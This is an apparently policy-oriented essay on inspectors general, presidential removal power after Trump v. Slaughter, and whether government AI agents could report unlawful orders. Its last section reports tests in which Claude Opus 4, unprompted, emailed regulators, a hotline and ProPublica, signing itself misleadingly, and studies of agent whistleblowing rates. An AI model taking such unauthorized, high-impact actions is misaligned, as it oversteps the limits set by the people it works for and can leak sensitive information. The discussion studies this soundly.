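*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court decision that Reyes had waited for, is now the main authority on the President's power to fire officials. Congress had allowed the President to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these. The Court held, six to three, that the limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

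Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion begins with Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasons that the President needs subordinates to do this, and that if he can't dismiss them, they can use his power against his wishes and he is no longer responsible for what they do. Roberts also cites the First Congress, which in 1789 debated who could remove the head of the new foreign affairs department and passed a law that assumed the President already had that power. In that debate, James Madison argued for a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the President, and from the President to the public.

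This argument is also about abuse of power. Alexander Hamilton wrote that an executive of several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each can blame the others. With one person in charge, voters know whom to punish. Roberts added that officials independent of the President are still subject to politics, since they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

The last point applies to inspectors general with some force. They already report to Congress, and an inspector general whom the President could not remove might pay much more attention to the committee that sets the office's budget than to the elected head of the executive branch. The inspector general could also spend years on a bad investigation of the President's staff, and nobody in the executive branch could end it. Supporters of presidential control needn't approve of firing inspectors general for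 doing their jobs. They can hold that Congress and the voters should punish a President who does so, rather than have an official who answers to no one.

In the running example, supporters of presidential control might add that the inspector general's view of the law is not the only reasonable one. If the Justice Department's lawyers had approved the search of the twenty names, an inspector general who kept treating it as unlawful would be disputing the President's reading of the law. The President would then have a reason for the removal other than a wish to hide wrongdoing.

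Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution values stability and impartial administration as well as accountability to the President, and that the weight each deserves depends on the job. She quoted *Humphrey's Executor*, which reasoned that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". She also disputed the history, pointing to early bodies that included members whom the President could not remove, and noted that the Constitution mentions removal only by impeachment. In her view, the Court should have kept the reasonable balance that Congress and past Presidents had struck over more than a century.

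The dissent's reasoning suits an inspector general even better than a trade commissioner. Voters can hold a President responsible only for what they know about, and inspectors general are among the people who uncover misconduct. If the President can dismiss the investigator before the public learns of the files on twenty critics, the chain of accountability that Roberts described fails at its last link, between the President and the voters. The majority would presumably answer that Congress has its own investigators and that the press and the courts remain as checks.

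Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared some of the dissent's concern. He warned in a separate opinion that Presidents would now control many agencies' powers to make rules, bring cases and judge them, and could combine those powers against people they disliked. He wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He proposed that the courts return lawmaking to Congress and judging to the judiciary. He did not propose protecting more executive branch officials from removal.

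### Does an inspector general exercise executive power?

*Slaughter* has little direct effect on inspectors general, because the President could already remove them at will. The case was not about inspectors general, but it matters for whether the removal notice is valid and whether Congress could now add the for-cause protection it dropped in 2008.

The answer to the second question depends on whether inspectors general exercise executive power. The majority named three things the FTC does that are clearly executive: making binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court. Inspectors general do none of these in their ordinary work. The Court also repeated an older distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as helping Congress make laws. An inspector general's audits and reports to Congress sound a lot like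 the latter.

But in the same opinion, the Court called investigative powers "quintessentially executive". Inspectors general issue subpoenas to private companies, and some of their staff make arrests. They also work inside executive departments, under the general supervision of officials who answer to the President. The Court said that anyone within the President's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, which seems to describe an inspector general. The majority wrote that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them on the President.

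The work of inspectors general therefore falls on both sides of the Court's line. A court might accept for-cause protection for an official who only audited agencies and reported to Congress, especially one outside the departments. It would be much less likely to accept it for today's inspectors general, who also conduct criminal investigations. The investigation in the running example would be mostly fact-finding about the government's own conduct, the part of the job that looks least like enforcing the law against the public, but the office's other work could still defeat the protection.

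The Federal Reserve is the one notable exception so far. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, because the administration had not let her argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, created in 1791 and 1816. Inspectors general would find it hard to claim a similar tradition because the modern office dates from 1978.

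### Is the removal notice still valid?

The removal notice is easier to defend than for-cause protection because it doesn't limit a President's reasons for removing an inspector general and delays the removal by only 30 days. Congress also has an interest in knowing why an official who reports to it has lost the job. Cook's case shows that the Court will sometimes enforce a procedure before a removal, although she, unlike inspectors general, had valid for-cause protection.

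The government can reasonably reply that, for a month, the law keeps in office someone the President has decided he cannot trust, with access to the agency's secrets. The majority in *Slaughter* wrote that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work", and it quoted Madison's view that the legislature may not "diminish or modify" the removal power. If that is literally true, even a short delay is a problem.

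A court could uphold the rule's duty to give reasons but strike down the waiting period. Congress would then receive the reasons only as the inspector general was leaving. It would still learn from them which cases to ask about, but the inspector general would no longer have a month to brief the committees and hand over the evidence.

### Inferior officers and staff

Congress may have more freedom to limit the removal of "inferior officers", whose work a higher official directs and supervises. In 1886 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect an inferior officer appointed by a department head from removal. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) it upheld similar protection for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials. *Slaughter* did not overrule either decision. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter*'s reasoning raises the questions of whether Congress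 can still limit such removals and whether the President can directly fire an officer whom a department head appointed. Sotomayor thought the majority's logic gave no reason to limit the ruling to top officials. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

The Court has since narrowed the *Morrison* exception, which covered the independent counsel, to officers with "limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority". An inspector general resembles an independent counsel in that both investigate powerful people and neither makes policy. But the Defense Department's inspector general runs a large permanent office, while an independent counsel handled one matter and then left.

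The more freely an inspector general can act without the agency head's permission, the less he or she looks like an inferior officer, whom Congress can more easily protect from removal. The Defense Secretary can prohibit certain investigations, which may make that department's inspector general more "inferior" and so easier to protect. An inspector general appointed by an agency head, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's, probably has the best claim to inferior-officer status. Congress could try for-cause protection for these inspectors general first, though they depend most on their agencies for money.

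The investigators who work for an inspector general have separate protection under civil service law, which Senate-confirmed officials lack. The administration has argued that Article II lets it ignore that law too. Judge Jesse Furman rejected this argument in October 2026 in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, a suit by Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had fired by email. He wrote that the argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). Another court allowed a similar challenge, over the firing of an immigration judge, to go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

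These are trial court decisions, and higher courts may disagree. For now, under these rulings, a President can dismiss an inspector general more easily than the investigator reviewing the AI's log, though the investigator's supervisor can still assign her other work.

### What would happen to a pending AI report

Suppose the Defense Department's inspector general has opened an investigation into the order for files on twenty critics, and the President removes the inspector general two months later. The removal changes very little in law. The case remains open, the office keeps the AI report and any log it has copied, and the first assistant takes over the same day with the same powers.

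Past cases give some reason for optimism. After Trump removed Linick, the State Department inspector general's office still published its review of the Saudi arms sale in August 2020. In April 2021 it reported that Pompeo had broken ethics rules by using staff for personal errands, but he had already left, so the finding came too late to affect how he ran the department. Stebbins's Signal report is a better example, because it came from the office that would handle the running example and criticized a Secretary who was still serving.

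But Congress had asked for the Signal report, and the messages were public knowledge. An AI report from a classified network might be known only to the official who gave the order and a few people in the inspector general's office. If the new head closed the case or moved its investigators elsewhere, perhaps nobody outside would notice. NOTUS found canceled reports and deleted web pages at inspector general offices under the current administration. Stopping an evaluation before it starts leaves even less of a trace than canceling it later. Moring, the Defense Department's new inspector general, froze a staff proposal to evaluate the military's strikes on suspected drug boats, partly because he wanted to consult the department's leaders first, according to a New York Times report that Executive Functions cites.

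A human whistleblower whose case stalls can call the office, complain to a member of Congress or talk to a lawyer. The AI agent probably wouldn't know that its case had stalled. Unless somebody designed it to check on old reports, it would send one message and go back to writing summaries about foreign officers. The inspector general's staff would have to continue the case, and they would have just seen their boss removed. Executive Functions quotes a Washington Post report that career officials in these offices fear more cuts if they don't seem loyal enough.

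The length of investigations makes this worse. The Defense Department's have often taken well over a year, which gives a President who objects to one many months in which to act. The inspector general can best protect the case by informing Congress early, preferably with a seven-day letter in the first weeks, because the committees will still have the information after a removal. An inspector general who waits for a complete report before telling anyone risks losing the chance, since the emails of January 2025 took effect at once and left those fired no working days in which to brief a successor.

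Whether the President would remove the inspector general also depends on who wanted the files. The Secretary cannot remove the department's inspector general and would have to persuade the President to do it, as Pompeo did with Linick. If a mid-level official acted alone, the President would have little reason to get involved. If the order came from the White House, the President could lawfully remove the inspector general by sending Congress a notice and waiting 30 days. The notice would have to give detailed, case-specific reasons, and giving the true ones would reveal the investigation to Congress. A President could instead give a false reason, or send no notice and risk a lawsuit over a month's pay.

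## How have inspectors general handled reports of unlawful conduct from people?

Inspectors general have often documented unlawful conduct by powerful officials, including at the CIA and the FBI. They have seldom stopped it quickly, and the senior officials responsible have rarely faced a penalty. Since 2019, two complaints meant for Congress have stalled in the office of the Director of National Intelligence. Nobody has described a case in which a government AI complained to an inspector general, so the best available evidence of how these offices would respond is how they have handled complaints from people.

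### Five reviews after September 11

*Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), by the Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar, is the best-known study of inspectors general and national security. It examines five inspector general reviews of policies that followed the September 11, 2001, attacks. The reviews covered the detention of hundreds of Muslim immigrants, the FBI's use of national security letters (which demand phone and email records without a judge's approval), the CIA's interrogations of terrorism suspects, the transfer of the Canadian citizen Maher Arar to Syria, and the military's monitoring of domestic protests.

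Sinnar judged the reviews by five goals: making secret practices public, identifying violations, helping victims, holding officials accountable, and changing the rules to prevent repeats. The stronger reviews did well on the first two and often led agencies to improve their procedures. They did little for most victims, and senior leaders largely escaped consequences.

In one success, the Justice Department's inspector general revealed in 2007 that the FBI had misused "exigent letters" to get customers' phone records. On hundreds of occasions, the FBI had falsely told phone companies that there was an emergency and that it had already requested grand jury subpoenas. The customers didn't know, so they couldn't sue. The FBI banned the practice after the inspector general exposed it. Sinnar (2012), in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, adds that the FBI's use of the letters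 had already fallen sharply once people knew about the investigation, which is good evidence that an investigation can deter misconduct before anyone publishes a finding. However, the FBI then claimed a new legal basis for asking companies for such records, and Congress had not acted on the inspector general's request to control it.

The same office also criticized conduct that government lawyers had approved. In 2003 it faulted the detention of immigrants whom officials had arbitrarily treated as suspects and held in very harsh conditions, although the Office of Legal Counsel considered the detentions lawful and no court had yet ruled. The criticism helped some former detainees obtain a settlement. An inspector general who received the AI report in the running example could likewise fault the files on twenty critics even if the department's lawyers had approved them, because an inspector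 general can call a practice abusive without ruling that it is illegal.

The inspectors general did not decide in any of the five reviews whether the government had violated anyone's constitutional rights. Sinnar suggests that they may see such questions as outside their expertise or as the Office of Legal Counsel's job. An AI report would therefore do better to cite the Privacy Act's specific rules than to rely on the First Amendment alone.

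The Arar review was much slower. Officials sent Arar to Syria in 2002, where he was tortured. The Homeland Security inspector general investigated at the request of Representative John Conyers, according to a letter from the Brennan Center, a policy institute (Brennan Center, 2010). Conyers asked in 2003, and the office published its report in 2008. Sinnar blames some of the delay on the department, which was slow to provide information. Arar had been free since 2003, so the report came too late to protect him, though it could still explain what happened.

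Sinnar's *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015) looks at the Justice Department's inspector general and other internal offices that monitor rights. It warns that such offices can drift from protecting rights toward protecting national security, and says they have a "necessary but limited role".

### Files on American critics

The closest precedents for the running example are cases of intelligence agencies collecting information about protesters. Presidents Johnson and Nixon authorized Operation Chaos to find foreign agitators in the movement against the Vietnam War, and under it the CIA opened files on thousands of Americans, according to War on the Rocks' *An Attack on Inspector General Signals Something Much Bigger*. In 1972 the CIA's inspector general reported that officers overseas were worried about monitoring the political views of Americans not suspected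 of espionage. The CIA narrowed the program and closed it in 1974, months before The New York Times revealed it. The inspector general had no statutory independence then, and the operation had been running for about five years, but the office did bring ordinary officers' worries to senior management.

The Defense Department's case is less encouraging. Its TALON database, which collected reports of possible threats to military bases, also came to hold reports on peaceful antiwar protests. NBC News revealed this in December 2005, and Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the department's inspector general to investigate. The office concluded in June 2007 that the department had collected the information lawfully, as law enforcement material, but had not followed a rule about deleting it after 90 days. The department closed the database that September.

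The official in the running example could similarly say that the twenty files were meant to protect the department's staff from threats. That would be harder to believe about a list that includes two journalists and a retired general. Still, the office that would receive the AI report has accepted that kind of defense before, in a case the press had already exposed.

The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes a more recent complaint, alleging that a former intelligence employee had told a subordinate to collect information on "U.S. persons", a category that includes all American citizens, in violation of executive-branch rules. The office decided that this was not an urgent concern because no collection had taken place, the alleged instruction might have been only part of a discussion, witnesses contradicted the complainant, and no records supported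 the claim.

An AI agent's log would have helped with most of these problems. But an agent that refuses to compile the files can weaken its own complaint, because if no one else compiles them, the inspector general could again find that no collection occurred. The order would still be worth investigating, because the official might try again, but an office that considers only completed harm could easily miss that risk.

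### Secret programs that lawyers had approved

The CIA's interrogation program is the clearest case of an inspector general investigating conduct that the government's lawyers had approved. Some of the first reports came from management. In November 2002 the CIA's head of operations told the inspector general, John Helgerson, about the program and an incident he had sent a team to investigate. In January 2003 the head of operations reported that staff had used unauthorized techniques on a prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Other employees told the inspector general's office that they feared human rights violations.

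Helgerson began a review that month and finished it on May 7, 2004. His office found that one officer had threatened Nashiri with a handgun and a power drill. It also found that interrogators had waterboarded another prisoner 183 times, although the CIA had told the Justice Department that any repetition would not be substantial. The government's legal advice had permitted harsh methods, but the CIA had gone beyond what it allowed.

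CIA director George Tenet suspended the harsh techniques in June 2004, and the Office of Legal Counsel withdrew one of its main opinions that month. Sinnar notes that Helgerson's report reportedly contributed to the withdrawal. But the CIA resumed some of the techniques that summer, and new legal opinions approved them in 2005. The program ended only when President Obama banned such methods in January 2009.

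The public did not see a redacted version of the report until August 2009. Attorney General Eric Holder said that reading the report had helped persuade him to reopen criminal investigations, but prosecutors closed the last of these in 2012 without charges. A court had convicted one CIA contractor in 2006 of assaulting a prisoner who died in Afghanistan, but no senior official faced charges.

In 2007, the CIA's director ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's work, which led the inspector general's office to accept an ombudsman for complaints against the inspector general and a new "quality control" officer. Neither change is unreasonable on its face, but the CIA imposed them after its inspector general had embarrassed it.

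The review of the President's Surveillance Program had a different origin. President George W. Bush authorized the program in October 2001, allowing the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without court warrants and collect large quantities of data about Americans' calls and emails. The White House tightly restricted knowledge of the program, and even the NSA's inspector general did not get access until August 2002.

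A Justice Department lawyer, Thomas Tamm, learned of a secret surveillance program and contacted The New York Times, which published its first story in December 2005. By early 2007 the administration had placed the program under the FISA court's authority. In July 2008 Congress ordered five inspectors general, from the Defense and Justice departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to review it together.

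On July 10, 2009, the inspectors general published an unclassified report on the President's Surveillance Program. They called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the Justice Department had relied on one lawyer, John Yoo, for its first legal assessment of the program. They also found that the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Yoo and former Attorney General John Ashcroft declined interviews, and the inspectors general could not compel them to talk.

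The five offices gave the public a much better account of the warrantless program than it would otherwise have had. But the program had already ended, the press had already exposed it, and nobody lost a job because of the report.

### What happened to people who complained

In September 2002, William Binney, two other retired NSA officials and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive technology project at the agency. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, helped the investigators. In 2004, the inspector general's office completed an audit that was critical of Trailblazer.

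The complaint was mainly about waste, but investigators later suspected the complainants of being sources for the surveillance story. FBI agents searched their homes in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged Drake with ten felonies over his handling of classified information and contacts with a reporter. The case collapsed the following year, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that the office had helped the Justice Department identify Drake. Although the prosecution did not depend on the complaint, it would give other employees a good reason to avoid the hotline.

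Broader figures are also discouraging. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 on an internal review of 190 reprisal claims at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had upheld one, after 742 days. Many of the other claims may have been weak, but it is hard to believe all of them were. The Intelligence Community Inspector General lists several later reprisal investigations, including four with unsubstantiated claims and one with a partly substantiated claim.

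An AI agent does not fear losing a security clearance, so it might report an order that an analyst would be too afraid to report. The inspector general would still need people to confirm what the official did after the agent refused, and those people might be afraid to talk.

*The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General* statistically analyzes the offices' outputs to test whether Congress's design of the offices protects them from political influence. It covers many more offices than Sinnar's five cases. But counting reports or recommendations can't show whether an unlawful order was stopped, and an office might publish many routine audits while avoiding one dangerous investigation. Brookings' *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness* describes pressures that such counts can miss, including stalled investigations, unavailable staff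 and incomplete answers.

### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

The Ukraine complaint reached Congress in about six weeks, although the executive branch initially withheld it. An intelligence employee filed it after learning, mostly from colleagues, about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on July 25, 2019. On the call, Trump asked Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent, while the administration was holding back military aid to Ukraine.

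The employee complained to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, on August 12. On August 26 Atkinson sent the complaint to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, with his finding that it was an urgent concern and appeared credible. Maguire had seven days under the law to forward it to Congress, but he consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on September 3 that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the President's call was not an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority.

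Atkinson told the intelligence committees on September 9 that a complaint existed, without describing it. The House committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena on September 13. Newspapers reported within days that the complaint involved Trump and Ukraine. On September 24 the House opened an impeachment inquiry, and the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release. Members of the committees read it on September 25, and the House committee published a redacted version the next day.

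The administration had released the military aid on September 11, two days after Atkinson's letter. By then, the House had also opened an investigation of the hold, and White House officials knew about the complaint, so it is hard to say which pressure led to the release. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump removed Atkinson two months later.

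The legal argument for withholding the complaint had some basis, because Congress had written the procedure for intelligence activities and a President's diplomatic call does not easily count as one. About seventy inspectors general still objected in October 2019 that the opinion would discourage whistleblowers and let agency heads overrule inspectors general.

Trump's supporters still dispute Atkinson's finding. ODNI's press release *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) objects that Atkinson relied on second-hand information from the complainant and two biased witnesses. Atkinson did rely on second-hand information, but he only had to decide, within 14 days, whether the complaint appeared credible. The White House's record of the call then confirmed the central claim about Biden.

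### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A later complaint took more than eight months to reach any member of Congress. It concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. According to a letter from the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026), it alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified intelligence report and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, both for political purposes.

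The complainant filed a one-page version in mid-April 2025 and completed the submission, with secret evidence, on May 21. On May 9, Gabbard placed an adviser who reported to her, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office. Her spokeswoman said he had found evidence of politicization there. There is no public evidence that Kirk influenced the complaint, but the arrangement was a bad one for an office about to investigate Gabbard.

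The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided on June 4 that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they appeared credible. Two days later the complainant asked to go directly to the intelligence committees, which requires security directions from the Director. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. The complainant's lawyers said they learned of this only in February 2026.

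The security directions did not arrive. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly. Christopher Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, became inspector general in October 2025 and kept asking. When he met Gabbard in December, she said she had been unaware of the problem and promised to provide directions as soon as practicable.

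Fox sent the committees a letter on February 2, 2026, the day The Wall Street Journal revealed the dispute. The next day the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and of the two intelligence committees, could read a heavily redacted copy of the complaint but could not keep it or take notes. A letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) shows that the complainant still had no directions for meeting the full committees on February 24. Gabbard's office had also told members that executive privilege prevented it from providing the intelligence report behind the complaint.

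Gabbard's side has some good points. The inspector general's office had received only one earlier urgent concern sensitive enough to require hand delivery to Congress, and Fox called this one the most sensitive so far. He blamed the delay partly on classification, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. He thought the complaint did not meet the urgent-concern standard, but he respected Johnson's decision and sent it anyway. Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said Gabbard had acted within her legal authority. The Senate committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, called the complaint "not credible".

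These points may justify close control of the documents, but they do not explain why the office took so long to write instructions for a secure meeting. Gabbard's lawyers replied that the law sets no deadline for those instructions, and that seems correct.

Congress had tried to fix the 2019 problem by giving inspectors general sole authority to decide what is an urgent concern. The Gabbard complaint stalled at a different step, the wait for security directions. A human officer who filed a complaint based on an AI report would need the same kind of directions if the inspector general did not find the complaint credible, and could wait just as long. The country had an acting intelligence chief by June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*), but no public evidence links the change to the complaint.

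### The Defense Department since 2025

The Signal case shows what the office in the running example can do when the facts are already public. On March 15, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the times of planned air strikes in Yemen to a Signal group that accidentally included Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic. Goldberg revealed the group on March 24. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee requested an investigation that week, and Steven Stebbins, the acting inspector general, announced one on April 3.

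Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. He also did not hand over his phone, so investigators relied partly on the messages that The Atlantic had published. In their December 4 report, they found that he had sent sensitive operational information over an unapproved app on a personal phone, which violated department policy and could have endangered pilots and the mission. They also noted that he had the authority to declassify the information. Hegseth called the result a "total exoneration" and kept his job.

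The evidence in the running example might be better than in the Signal investigation, because a government-owned log would not depend on a journalist's screenshots or on the official's cooperation. But that investigation took eight months even with bipartisan support and a published transcript.

The boat strikes are a harder test. Since September 2, 2025, the military has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the administration says carry drugs. Outside groups call the strikes illegal killings, but Justice Department lawyers have approved them. Platte Moring, the Defense Department's inspector general, at first reportedly froze his staff's proposal to evaluate the strikes.

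His office has since begun an evaluation. On May 11, 2026, it told department officials that it would examine whether the military had followed its six-phase Joint Targeting Cycle, which runs from a commander's intent to an assessment after the strike, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military’s boat strikes in Latin America* (2026). Military Times (2026) reported that the military had destroyed 58 vessels and killed at least 182 people by May 12. It is unclear whether the evaluation is the project Moring's staff had proposed or a narrower one.

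The evaluation concerns procedure, so the office could find that commanders completed all six phases and still not decide whether they could lawfully kill the people on board. That may be sensible for auditors when lawyers disagree about the law. It also resembles the avoidance of constitutional questions that Sinnar found. The office would not say when it would finish, and it does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026. The strikes have continued, and one on November 30 killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

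But Moring's office has also criticized Hegseth's department. On May 14, 2026, it reported that the department had cut its work on preventing civilian casualties so severely that it could not adequately protect civilians in conflict zones (The Intercept, 2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* explains that the office found violations of department policy and federal law. The report is one of the strongest counterexamples to the view that a Trump-appointed inspector general would never criticize a Trump cabinet member's policies.

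### Does an inspector general need political backing?

Support from Congress or the White House may plausibly explain when inspectors general succeed. Congress ordered the surveillance review and required the Justice Department's inspector general to examine national security letters. Senators from both parties requested the Signal investigation. In 2019 a House majority wanted the Ukraine complaint and could issue subpoenas. In 2026 the Republican leaders of both intelligence committees backed Gabbard, which made further investigation less likely, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

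The explanation works less well for investigations that inspectors general start themselves. Helgerson did not need a congressional request to review the CIA's interrogations. The boat-strike evaluation was "self-initiated", and Bloomberg Government's *Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean* (2026) reports that it was not a response to a congressional query. In August 2026 an inspector general's report faulted the NSA because its nondisclosure agreements lacked the required language on whistleblowers' rights, even though the administration was considering a standard agreement for the whole government (Wagner, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*, 2026).

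Homeland Security is an ambiguous case. When Inspector General Joseph Cuffari accused the department of obstruction in a letter, his support in Congress came mainly from the Democratic minority. If the White House already wanted Secretary Kristi Noem out, as Executive Functions suggests, its lack of support for her mattered more than any support for Cuffari. The letter alone did not get his investigators the records they wanted.

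The Labor Department is the hardest case for the theory. Its inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, investigated Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer over allegations about her personal conduct and official travel, which she denied. There is no obvious congressional sponsor. Still, an investigation of one secretary's conduct does not threaten a policy that the President values.

Political backing therefore seems unnecessary for starting an investigation or even publishing a harsh report. It matters more when an agency head withholds a complaint, or when someone outside the inspector general's office has to end the conduct. Even then, it is hard to tell whether the backing made the difference, because members of Congress prefer to support cases with strong evidence, and those cases might have gone well without their help.

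This is awkward for AI reports from classified networks, because Congress can't support an investigation it has never heard of.

### What the cases can tell us

The table gives the outcomes of the main cases as of early December 2026.

| Case | Did the conduct stop? | How did it become known? | Was anyone punished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA interrogations | Briefly in 2004, then for good in 2009 | Press reports, then a redacted report five years after its completion | One contractor convicted, no senior official |
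| President's Surveillance Program | It moved under the FISA court before the joint review | The press, then the 2009 report | No |
| FBI exigent letters | Yes, after the inspector general investigated | The inspector general's 2007 report | The office did not recommend discipline for senior leaders |
| Ukraine complaint | The aid resumed, for disputed reasons | Congress read the complaint after six weeks | The House impeached Trump and the Senate acquitted him |
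| Complaint about Gabbard | Unclear | Eight leaders read a redacted copy after more than eight months | No |
| Signal messages | The strikes were over before the investigation | The press, then a report eight months later | No |
| Boat strikes | No | The administration announced them | No, and the evaluation appears unfinished |

These cases are a poor guide to how often inspectors general succeed. Nearly all of them involved famous people, and most became known because a complaint or investigation led to a public fight. There might be no public record if an inspector general quietly persuaded an agency head to cancel an unlawful order, or if hotline staff discarded a serious complaint and the complainant gave up.

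The bias therefore runs in both directions, and its size is unknown. Sinnar's five cases have a similar limit, because she studied investigations that inspectors general had carried out and could not count those they never opened. The seven urgent-concern submissions in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's 2026 report are closer to a complete sample, at least for one office over six months. The office sent none of the seven to Congress. It found that three were not urgent and turned away two complainants who lacked legal standing. One complainant withdrew, and one case remained open. Outsiders can't check whether those decisions were right, because they see only the office's own short summaries.

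## Would AI reports be reliable, and could the offices handle them?

AI models can write detailed reports to an inspector general, and at least one has done so in a test. Public tests do not show how often such reports would be right. Unlawful orders are presumably rare, so even an agent that seldom makes mistakes could send many more false reports than true ones. The offices that would have to separate the true reports from the false ones have been losing staff since the end of 2024.

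### A model that emailed a hotline

Anthropic described the test in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's behavior and risks). The model was working as an information management assistant at a simulated drug company. While answering a simulated user's simple, loosely related question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the user could intervene, it emailed the FDA and the hotline of the inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services, and copied the whistleblower office of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organization ProPublica.

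The email was quite good as a complaint. It gave the real number of adverse events and the number the company planned to report, cited an internal memo by date, and warned that the company would destroy the original data on November 14. Hotline staff would have known what to preserve and how soon. But the model signed the email as both "AI Assistant" and "Clinical Data Analyst", which could mislead a reader about who was complaining, and it offered to testify. It also copied ProPublica, which would have been a serious leak if the evidence had been classified.

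The model's standing instructions had encouraged this by telling it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme actions with subtler instructions.

One transcript isn't enough to estimate a rate, and neither is the system card's count of high-impact actions. Anthropic had an AI auditor hold 414 conversations with Claude Opus 4, based on a list of 207 situations. In 58 of them, the model took a surprising, high-impact action that nobody had directly requested, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. The 58 include drastic actions of every type, and many of the situations were designed to provoke trouble.

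*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) studied the behavior more systematically by placing agents from several developers in staged workplaces where someone was doing wrong. The rate of reporting to outsiders varied widely between model families. Telling agents to act morally raised the rate substantially. More complicated tasks lowered it, as did providing more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agents other obvious things to do.

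A government AI agent with a demanding job and many tools might therefore stay silent about an order that the same model would report in a simple test. A contractor who rewrote the agent's standing instructions might also change how many reports an inspector general receives, even if officials behaved as before. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

### Reporting without permission

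In these tests, the models decided for themselves to report and chose the recipients. With an official channel, the government would decide in advance what an agent should report and to whom. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper that argues for enabling AI agents to blow the whistle, quotes a definition of whistleblowing as a "deliberate non-obligatory act of disclosure". An agent that follows a standing rule to send suspicious orders to an inspector general is closer to a bank reporting suspicious transactions to the Treasury.

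The rules that AI developers write for their models treat unauthorized reports to outsiders very differently from reports through an approved channel. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a "constitution" for Claude, which Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, describes as an 84-page document meant to instill "good judgment" and "ethical character". But the January version tells Claude to rule out, for now, reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for such reports. The constitution does let Claude use a designated channel when someone with the proper authority has approved it for that kind of concern.

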